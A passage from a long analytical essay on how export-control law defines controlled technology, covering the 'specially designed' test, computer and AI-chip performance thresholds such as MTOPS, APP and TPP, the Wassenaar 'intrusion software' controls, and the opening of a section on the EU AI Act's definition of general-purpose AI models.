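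| Result | Not specially designed | Specially designed |

The company can send the bolt to most countries without a licence, but it needs a licence or a formal exception to export the bracket to any country except Canada.

The comments changed how the rule treats the bolt. The 2012 draft would have exempted it only if bolts of that type were common in unlisted products. Many companies had complained about the treatment of small changes in form or fit, and the final rule exempts every fastener, whatever its form or fit.

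The exemption for shared use would have released the same bracket if the company had planned from the start to sell it to airliner manufacturers as well. The company would need documents from that time to prove this, such as marketing plans, contracts or patent applications. Later events can also release a part. The 2012 draft gives the example of a radiator designed in the 1980s for large military vehicles, which became cheap enough for a manufacturer to put in a fire truck. Once the truck was in production, the radiator was no longer specially designed.

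Design intent therefore matters despite Commerce's original objective, but it can only help the exporter. The "specially designed" definition looks mainly at the developer's purpose, which is easier to document than the current holder's purpose, the one that counts under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What exporters still dispute

The 2013 test replaced a court opinion with a series of yes-or-no questions, so two companies with the same facts should now get the same answer. Commerce also turned the test into an online questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*. As a trade-off, the drafters accepted that the test would sometimes cover too much and that the number of controlled items might rise.

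The law firm Orrick's bulletin *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013) calls the provision "elaborate and unnatural", a fair description of a test that asks eight questions about a part as simple as a bracket. The seismic equipment company ION Geophysical warned that the 2012 draft would lead to stricter controls on goods already on the Commerce list, a reasonable concern for any firm that had relied on the exclusive-use reading. The document rule is also hard on small firms and distributors, who may be unable to prove what another company's engineers intended decades ago. Without the records, they cannot use the exemptions based on intent.

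Two commenters cited the 1975 CoCom minutes to argue that "specially designed" should mean exclusive use. Commerce replied that CoCom no longer existed, a weak answer because CoCom's successor had taken over much of its list. Its better reason was that such a narrow definition would not protect national security, as the control panel sent to India illustrates.

In 2018 the Export Control Reform Act replaced the 1979 Act, which had required a list of militarily critical technologies. Congress set a similar task by telling agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". Commerce consulted the public about both categories, and in 2022 it stopped trying to distinguish between them.

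The shared lists have become harder to change because Russia is a Wassenaar member and relations have collapsed since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and some allies have introduced several new controls outside the Arrangement, including some on quantum computers in 2024. The definition of "specially designed" is also national. When Commerce wrote its rule, only one of the four main export control groups, the Missile Technology Control Regime, had defined the phrase, so officials in another Wassenaar country may classify the same bracket differently.

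## Defining by a number: computer speed from 1993 to AI chips

For more than thirty years, governments have used a number to define which computers need an export licence. The number is the computer's top speed, which engineers can work out from the manufacturer's specifications. This makes a computer easier to classify than a bracket, whose exporter may need marketing plans from decades ago to show that it is not "specially designed" for a military aircraft. Speed is a proxy for what a buyer could do with the machine, and drafters have had to revise both the limit and the formula as computers changed.

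### What the speed stood for

Governments worried most about nuclear weapons. A country that has already tested bombs can simulate explosions on a fast computer, which lets it improve its weapons with fewer tests and hide its progress. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, also mentions codebreaking, conventional weapons design and battle management.

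The link between computer speed and weapons design was always loose. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. A useful simulation needs secret data from real tests as well as a fast machine. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer with about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced Pentium chips.

In the 1980s there were few supercomputers, and American and Japanese companies made nearly all of them. The two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries. Exports became harder to control as fast machines spread. In the 1990s Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them in the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

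### Millions of theoretical operations

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which dates from 1993, measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An engineer worked out the maximum speed of each processor and added the speeds together, discounting some of them because processors working together rarely reach their full combined speed. The fastest processor counted in full. If the processors shared memory, each of the others counted for 75%, so a computer with four 1,000-MTOPS processors had a rating of 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. If they exchanged data over links instead, the discount also depended on the speed of the links and the number of processors. Each processor beyond the 256th counted for at most 30%.

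Officials then had to keep raising the limit. From 1996 they sorted countries into tiers, and the most contested limit was the one for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence:

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
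| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The dates are when the government announced each change, and some changes took effect months later. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office computer could have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 limits.

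In November 1997 Congress made the limit harder to adjust by writing both the number and its unit into a statute, which was unusual for export law. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The President could raise that figure only by justifying the change to Congress and then waiting six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

### Complaints about the measure

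McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise three reports from 2000 and 2001 that called for an end to MTOPS. GAO, the congressional auditor, objected that the measure depended on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought no single number could describe a networked system. The Defense Science Board preferred controls on software.

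All three had clusters in mind, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network. A buyer could import machines that were each below the limit and link them into a system far above it. A congressional committee had reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this.

GAO also criticised officials for basing the limits on what was already on sale, without establishing which military uses each level of speed would allow. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of the chips would reach 190,000 MTOPS.

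Supporters of MTOPS replied that everyone knew how to use it and that an imperfect measure was better than none. Their argument had some merit, since the alternatives were difficult to define. Counting processors would have been hard because GAO found no agreement in the industry on what a processor is. A formula that included memory or connection speed would have required manufacturers to disclose more trade secrets.

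### Weighted teraflops

In 2004 the US Defense and Energy Departments reviewed what they used fast computers for and ran benchmark tests. The review singled out vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. These suit some important military calculations, and few companies made them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP treated vector computers much like collections of cheap microprocessors. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which chips perform for video and sound, and this could double a cheap chip's apparent power for scientific work.

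The United States and Japan jointly proposed a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in 2005. A group of technical experts from the Wassenaar states recommended it that September, and the states adopted it in December. An engineer calculates it in four steps:

1. For each processor, count the additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers that it can perform in one clock cycle. These long numbers give the precision that scientific simulation needs.
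2. Multiply by the number of cycles per second.
3. Multiply by a weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.
4. Add up the results for all the processors.

In symbols, APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ, where R is each processor's speed and W is its weight. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

Suppose an ordinary chip has eight cores, each performing four 64-bit operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second. Its speed is 8 × 4 × 2.5 = 80 billion operations per second, or 80 gigaflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 24 gigaflops, or 0.024 WT. The 2006 rule required a licence for computers above 0.75 WT, so a machine could have 31 of these chips (0.744 WT) without exceeding the limit, but not 32 (0.768 WT). If they were vector processors of the same speed, each would score 0.072 WT, and 11 would exceed the limit.

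The weights estimate how much of its top speed each type of computer was likely to reach on the work that concerned the drafters. The bureau based 0.9 on an analysis of military applications and a standard benchmark. It called 0.3 a "rough approximation" for other computers and acknowledged that their efficiency varied widely. The weights also suited the policy, because there was little point in controlling clusters built from ordinary parts. China had already built some that ranked among the world's fastest computers. Multiplying the speed of such clusters by 0.3 released many of them from control, while vector machines remained controlled.

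To make the weights enforceable, the experts had to define a vector processor. Under their definition, it has at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding at least 64 numbers. The experts dealt with the argument about clusters by leaving computers that buyers link through a local network or by software out of the formula.

Commerce expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%, a drop of only six over the next six months. The text also contained a mistake in an exception meant to allow exports of know-how for computers up to 0.1 WT. The entry for software gave the limit correctly, but the entry for technology read "exceeding 0.1", which would have allowed exports of the more sensitive know-how and restricted the rest.

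The old measure remained in the entries for single microprocessors until November 2007, when Commerce replaced it with plain gigaflops. APP is still in use, though the Wassenaar states have since raised the limit for computers to 70 WT. In a compliance document for its server processors, AMD (2026) lists a single chip at 5.391 WT, about seven times the limit that applied to a whole computer in 2006.

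### The first limits on AI chips

APP's designers had removed short numbers from the formula because counting them inflated the scores of cheap chips. But AI developers train their models mostly with short numbers, usually of 16 bits or fewer. Under the 2006 formula, a chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers has a speed of zero, however good it is at training AI.

On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced a separate entry for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both a speed threshold and a data-exchange threshold. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

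Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it just met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a Chinese version of its newer and much faster chip, the H100, in the same way. This version, the H800, had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its slower links made it legal to sell without a licence.

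The engineers had correctly identified two properties that matter for training, but the legal text joined them with "and". This made the definition too narrow, because a designer could avoid the controls by reducing only one. Slower links were inconvenient, but customers could still train large models.

Commerce had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include engineers from industry, before it issued the 2022 rule. It published the rule without a public draft to keep Chinese buyers from stockpiling. One company argued that only the few people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the text. Others pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the speed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the first complaint and accepted the second. The bureau worked extensively with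 the committees on a new formula.

### Total processing performance

The October 2023 rule dropped the condition on links and introduced total processing performance (TPP). TPP is 2 times the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the length of the numbers in bits. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most AI computation consists of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because engineers usually count each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

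The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large controlled chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit. Commerce set these limits for chips that companies design or market for data centres:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment for China |
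|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption that Commerce will refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify Commerce, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |

Nvidia answered with the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 fell outside all four rows of the table, so Nvidia could sell it in China without notifying anyone.

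The H20 is as large as the H100 but has only about 15% of its TPP, so its performance density is much lower. Low density normally indicates old manufacturing technology, but Nvidia could achieve it here by leaving much of a modern chip unused. The H20 also reads data from memory faster than the H100. Memory speed has little effect on TPP, but it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

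For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, only the limit of 4,800 applied, so that Commerce would not control more and more gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,285. Within weeks of the new rule taking effect, Nvidia announced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

### Limits drawn around existing chips

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. The letter referred to the speed of the chip's memory and links, which the published formula did not measure. That summer the government agreed to grant licences. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X there, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

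The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set numerical limits to implement the announcement. Commerce now considers applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials chose these limits to fit two chips, including the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the limits.

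The rule also makes it difficult to design a new chip to fit this gap. It covers only chips already on sale in the United States when Commerce published it. The applicant must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The total sent to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

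The 2023 limits still determine which chips are on the control list, but officials have added other tests around them:

- Memory: a December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, to the same entry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary.
- Manufacturing: a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, through approved designers, authorised designers or approved packaging companies. In November 2026 Commerce narrowed these routes for designers in countries that face licence requirements.
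- Location: the November rule requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, because Commerce fears that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- Remote access: the same rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

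The last of these uses TPP in a new way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, across one data centre or several linked ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Linked data centres count as one if their operators distribute work across them as a unified whole. Drafters had struggled with clusters in the 1990s and left them out in 2006, but they now had to define when several data centres count as one computer.

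The rule also has an exception based on purpose. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from the new requirement. These systems can use large amounts of computing power, but officials do not consider them the same kind of threat. The same chips can also train a language model, so an enforcer has to find out what a customer is running.

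Commerce issued this rule, but its officials apparently did not write it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites.

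### Building to the limit

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, the government would put export controls on it the next day. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the same month that Nvidia was working closely with the government on products that complied with the rules.

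Each position is reasonable. The limit is supposed to tell manufacturers what they may sell, and a company that stays below it is obeying the law. But officials wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI, and a chip 1% below the limit is nearly as useful to a Chinese developer as one just above it. The main advantage of a number over a phrase like "specially designed" is that an engineer can know before making a product whether it will be controlled. That advantage is lost if officials respond by controlling whatever a company builds next, as Raimondo proposed.

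The limits of the 1990s went out of date because all computers were getting faster, and officials could fix them by raising the number. AI chips are different because only a few companies design them, and China is a large enough market to justify a special version that stays within the limit. Raising the limit does not solve this problem, so officials have instead measured more properties, first density and then memory bandwidth, and each addition has made the rules harder to follow. Testing samples and limiting the rule to chips already on sale would probably protect better against redesign than another formula, though they work only while officials are willing to approve particular products.

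The numerical limits can still have an effect. The H20 was far slower at training than the chips American companies could buy. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both legal sources of Nvidia computing power for China, rentals abroad and cards that comply with the limits, were in short supply. Black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Some of the shortage came from Nvidia's own restrictions on rentals, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

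## Defining by technical behaviour: the case of "intrusion software"

An export limit on chips can be a number because speed matters to the buyer. Spyware, software planted on a phone or computer to monitor it secretly, has no comparable number, since a program that copies a dissident's emails can be small and slow. When governments decided to control the trade in spyware, they therefore described what the code does on the machine it enters. This caused problems because people who defend computers use many of the same techniques as people who break into them.

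### Spyware after the Arab Spring

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to governments accused of torture. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and campaigners pressed Britain to restrict such sales, according to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. FinFisher, from the Gamma group, and Remote Control System, from the Italian company Hacking Team, became notorious. Both companies said they sold only to governments.

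Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members added two entries to their shared control list in December 2013. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. It applies only to systems that perform every listed function, including mapping a person's contacts, so it is narrow and few people objected to it. The other entry concerns "intrusion software", and people argued about it for years. Because the members negotiate in private, Export Law Blog (2013) had to take the wording from a press release by the campaign group Privacy International.

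### The two halves of the definition

A program must pass two tests to count as intrusion software. Its makers must have "specially designed or modified" it either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The notes give three examples of these countermeasures:

- Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions that are stored in areas meant for data.
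- Address space layout randomisation loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory.
- Sandboxing confines a program to a closed-off part of the system.

The program must also either extract or modify data on the device, or modify "the standard execution path" of another program, meaning the sequence of instructions it normally follows, so that instructions from outside will run.

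The drafters excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run virtual computers), software that enforces copyright, and programs that owners install to track their own devices.

FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System fit the definition easily. Anderson examined their manuals and sales brochures for the digital rights organisation Access and found that Remote Control System could go silent when it detected that somebody was recording the device's network traffic. Anderson's study, *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, defends the 2013 entries as narrow controls on products that have no purpose except surveillance.

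### Controlling the tools around the spyware

The controls apply to systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. In FinFisher's case, the program on the victim's phone therefore needs no licence, but the console an officer uses to operate it does, as does the equipment that inserts it into ordinary downloads. According to Anderson, equipment of this kind in Turkmenistan gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

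The drafters chose this two-step design to protect research. Specialists who study malicious code have to send each other samples of it, and needing a licence for every sample would slow them down. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, participants in the negotiations said they had wanted to restrict commercial systems like FinFisher, but not exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or rootkits (code that hides an intruder's presence). The design also lets victims carry an infected phone across a border without exporting a controlled item.

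The Just Security article accepted this account of the drafters' intent but doubted that the wording achieved it. If a security auditor has a rootkit and a small program that installs it, it is hard to say where the rootkit ends and the installer begins. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) made a similar objection in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. Programmers constantly move functions out of a program and into libraries and code-generating tools, so a function could become subject to control merely because a programmer had moved it to a separate tool.

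The entry for know-how had a more obvious defect. It applied directly to the development of intrusion software, without the intermediate step that was supposed to protect researchers. As a result, they could export the code without a licence but might need one to explain to someone abroad how to write it.

### A debugger, a patch and a bug report

Debuggers, which programmers use routinely, show why security specialists read the definition so differently from its drafters. A debugger lets a programmer stop a running program at a chosen point by diverting it from its normal path. The definition excludes debuggers, but Bratus and colleagues point out that the part that diverts the program may not look like a debugger to a judge if it is distributed without the usual windows and menus. They add that most of the technical progress happens in this part.

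Live patching is a harder case. Some servers and industrial machines cannot stop for repairs, so engineers replace faulty code while the program is running, which changes its execution path. The patching tool must also search memory for functions that randomisation has moved, which in a literal sense defeats a protective countermeasure. No exclusion mentions patching, so on a literal reading the patch is intrusion software and a product specially designed to deliver it needs a licence.

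Anderson responds to such cases by arguing that "specially designed" sets a high threshold and excludes tools that could only incidentally serve a controlled purpose. This is a fair answer for many products, but it works less well for a patching tool that must find the hidden functions to do its job.

The two sides even disagree about BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering the execution path of Windows. Bratus and colleagues cite it as the kind of innovation the entry would hinder, while Anderson lists it as falling outside the definition. Anderson is probably right, because a program that alters the execution path meets the definition only if it also evades monitoring or defeats a protection.

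The most troubling case is a bug report. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a Japanese company's software and writes a short program to prove that the flaw is dangerous. If the program escapes from a sandbox, it is intrusion software, but it needs no licence. The explanation the company needs to understand the program could count as know-how for developing intrusion software, which does need a licence. Published information is exempt, so the researcher could lawfully publish the explanation for anyone to read, including criminals, but might have to wait for a licence to send it privately to the company. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* reports that many people later raised such scenarios with the US government.

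Anderson thought this reading was wrong and that vulnerability research was separate from developing intrusion software, but admitted that the definition resembled normal security work and urged licensing authorities not to interpret it broadly.

### The American proposal

The EU moved quickly. Several European companies had been implicated in the scandals, and by 2015 the EU had put intrusion software on its own control list. The United States published its version on 20 May 2015, and it was much broader than Anderson had hoped. In the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Commerce Department proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal also went into detail on several points:

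- It covered penetration testing products, which simulate attacks on a customer's network to find its weak points.
- It treated "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled know-how.
- Officials would presume refusal for products with rootkits or "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Applicants would have to hand over source code if officials asked for it.
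- Sellers of mass-market software would lose an exemption that they could normally use.

The last point mattered because Wassenaar has a general rule that exempts software anyone can buy and install without much help. Anderson had relied on this rule to show that the controls would not cover widely used security tools. The rule also separated cheap consumer spyware, such as the $40 program BlackShades, from FinFisher, which cost at least €1,170 per target.

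Commerce admitted that it did not know what effect the proposal would have and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. Security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against the proposal, and Google called it dangerously broad and vague. Four members of Congress pointed to the rule that showing controlled know-how to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. According to SecurityWeek, they said that researchers often report flaws to an anonymous email address and cannot know who will read the message. Companies might also be unable to share information about an attack with their own foreign offices in time.

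Memories of earlier controls on encryption made the reaction stronger. In the 1990s the United States had treated strong encryption software as a munition, and the FBI had spent three years investigating the author of one popular program. Bratus and colleagues argued that these controls had left the internet less secure, and feared that controls on research into software flaws would do the same. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes how the new dispute divided technology companies and civil liberties groups, which had been united in the earlier one. Human rights organisations had campaigned for the 2013 entries, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sided with the security industry.

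Campaign groups in Germany, Britain and the United States warned in a joint report that the old encryption controls had shown how a badly aimed rule could do more harm than good (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2014). Some human rights and internet freedom groups that supported controls on spyware also opposed the American text. Commerce withdrew the proposal the same year it was published.

### Two replacement definitions

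Bratus and colleagues, who criticised the entry, wanted to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software". This would cover software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator or the device's user or administrator had given informed permission. The proposal has a clear advantage, because spyware is useless to a government unless it sends data back, while a debugger or a patching tool does not need to send anyone's private data. But it also requires an interface that clearly explains why the data is being accessed and names every recipient. Bratus and colleagues insisted that the definition would not cover phone apps and online advertising, yet many apps would struggle to meet that standard.

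Microsoft made its proposal in 2016, when governments were already renegotiating the entry. *Rethinking Intrusion Software* (Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues, 2016), written by the company's staff, calls the existing definition "fatally overbroad" and lists work it could affect, from malware research and responses to break-ins to the small fixes that let old programs run on a new version of Windows. Officials said they had only a few products in mind, but this did not reassure Microsoft's staff, because small research teams cannot afford export lawyers to tell them whether the definition applies.

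Microsoft wanted export controls to cover "intrusion delivery platforms" instead. A product would be covered only if it could exploit a process to gain access to a system, evade analysis or protection, and either allow unauthorised access or destroy the system. Sales worth less than $1 million would be exempt, a threshold meant to separate hobbyists and researchers from governments.

Both parts of the proposal have problems. At FinFisher's lowest price, licences for 300 targets would have cost about €350,000, well under the limit. Another exception covered capabilities developed for modifying the security or functionality of a system, which fairly describes what spyware does. Microsoft's wording would have protected its own engineers better than the 2013 text, but it would also have given a spyware company's lawyers good grounds to argue that its products were exempt.

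### The changes of 2016 and 2017

In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls. The American delegation now included technical advisers from the security industry, among them Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company. But any change required the consent of all 41 members, more than half of them EU countries that already had the entry in their law. At the December 2016 meeting, the members agreed only to minor wording changes and refused the main American requests.

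The delegation had more success a year later. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes that the members published in December 2017. One changed "operation" of intrusion software and "communication" with it to "command and control". A laboratory tool can communicate with captured spyware without controlling it, so the new phrase more closely describes the police console that the drafters had in mind.

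The members also exempted software that only delivers updates, if the system's owner or administrator has authorised its operation. They exempted know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" as well. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means sharing information with those dealing with an attack.

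They did not change the definition of intrusion software itself. The table shows how the new wording applies to some common activities.

| Activity | Position after the 2017 changes |
|---|---|
| Explaining a flaw to the foreign company that must fix it | Exempt |
| Sharing details of an attack with the team responding to it | Exempt |
| Explaining an unpublished technique to a colleague abroad who has no part in fixing the flaw | The know-how entry can still apply |
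| Selling a tool that delivers authorised updates | Exempt, unless the updated program is itself intrusion software |
| Selling a specialised penetration testing product that controls hidden code | Can still need a licence |
| Selling a console for police spyware | Still needs a licence |

Symantec and FireEye had complained that the definition could cover their own security products, which hook into a system and change how it runs. If they were right, the condition on updates would exclude updates to those products from the exemption. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) add that the new notes do not explicitly exclude penetration testing tools or exploits. Some governments appear to use the entry to control advanced versions of both, because a buyer can turn them into weapons.

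The exemptions depend on who receives the information and whether the device's owner has agreed, and nobody can determine either from the code. An engineer can establish that a program changes another program's execution path, but the same change may be a repair or an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters faced the same difficulty with chlorine and included purpose in the definition from the beginning. The Wassenaar members added purpose later, and only for certain activities.

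### The American rule of 2021

The United States finally adopted the entries in October 2021. This time Commerce added a licence exception, which lets exporters send these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. It does not cover sales to government bodies in many countries of concern, or to most private buyers in a smaller group that includes China and Russia. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries in those countries can still receive most of the items.

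An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. Commerce estimated that, under the new entries, about 1,010 shipments would qualify for the exception and only 50 would need a licence. Commerce postponed the rule's effective date from January to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). The new date was more than eight years after the original agreement.

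### Where the fault lay

*Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) mainly contrasts the EU with the United States. Korzak, a cybersecurity researcher at Berkeley, draws three lessons. Export control officials used to weigh trade against security, but now must also consider human rights and the needs of computer defence. The American dispute delayed international action for years, so governments should not rely on a single instrument. These controls can have only a limited effect, because they cover few products, bind only the Wassenaar members and let each member apply them in its own way.

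The European experience suggests that much of the fault lay in the American proposal. EU countries applied the same definition from 2015 without comparable opposition, and the United States eventually kept it too, with a broad exception to make it tolerable. But uneven licensing offers another explanation for the muted reaction in Europe. Goodwin and colleagues reported that some governments were granting broad exemptions, sometimes privately to a handful of companies, while others issued few or no licences. They also cited a British student who had withheld part of a dissertation on getting past a Microsoft security tool. Such losses are hard to count because the research is never published.

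The definition was partly at fault, because no national exception could have given researchers in every country the same protection. The members had to repair the know-how entry themselves. Ruohonen and Kimppa think the governments did not involve people with enough technical knowledge in the drafting, and Microsoft wanted public scrutiny of any future cybersecurity entry before its adoption. More technical expertise or public scrutiny might have exposed the problem with bug reports, which security researchers noticed soon after they read the text.

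Moussouris, a former negotiator, argues in Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018) that governments have never managed to control software exports "with surgical precision" and suggests sanctions instead. The United States has since imposed sanctions on spyware companies and visa restrictions on people in the business. These measures can single out a company for what it has done, so governments don't need to define its technology.

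Bromley and Maletta defend export controls as one tool among several. Licence applications record who is selling what to whom, and they let governments refuse a sale or prosecute a company that evades the rules. The EU has also moved towards a definition by purpose. Its 2021 regulation defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", wording that would not cover a patching tool.

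Yet a better definition would not have stopped several of the worst abuses. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 that governments inside the EU had used spyware against critics and political opponents, and companies can send most spyware from one EU country to another without a licence. Of the 43 spyware manufacturers that SIPRI identified, 11 were in Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member and has weaker controls on intrusion software. Some companies also appear to offer spyware as an online service, and it is unclear how export rules apply when the customer never downloads the program.

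Governments have not given up on export controls for intrusion software. In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France had launched to deal with commercial hacking tools, produced a voluntary code of practice for states. In March 2026 SIPRI published *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), a guide for the code's supporters on using export controls to deal with these tools.

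## Defining by generality: the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model"

Governments and security researchers disagreed about how to describe intrusion software, but they agreed that it has a specific function. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can draft a contract, correct computer code or discuss a medical symptom. EU lawmakers spent two years working out how to define such models, and settled on the wide range of tasks they can perform as the defining feature.

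### A law built on purposes

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated what people use AI for. Software counted as an AI system if its developers had used a listed technique, such as machine learning or statistics, and it produced outputs such as predictions, decisions or content. The strictest duties applied to "high-risk" systems. The proposal classified systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, meaning the use their provider specified. Its list of high-risk uses included some in education, immigration and critical infrastructure.

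The idea of an intended purpose came from product safety law, where it works well because manufacturers know what a product such as a lift will be used for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that it also suited the AI that people worried about in the late 2010s. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It calculated a score from a few facts such as age and number of previous arrests. A program like that has one purpose, and much of the harm it can do comes from its data.

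The Commission had set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020. That June, OpenAI released GPT-3, then one of the best language models, which was not designed for any particular purpose. The Commission published its proposal ten months later without changing the approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped the outcome even after circumstances had changed.

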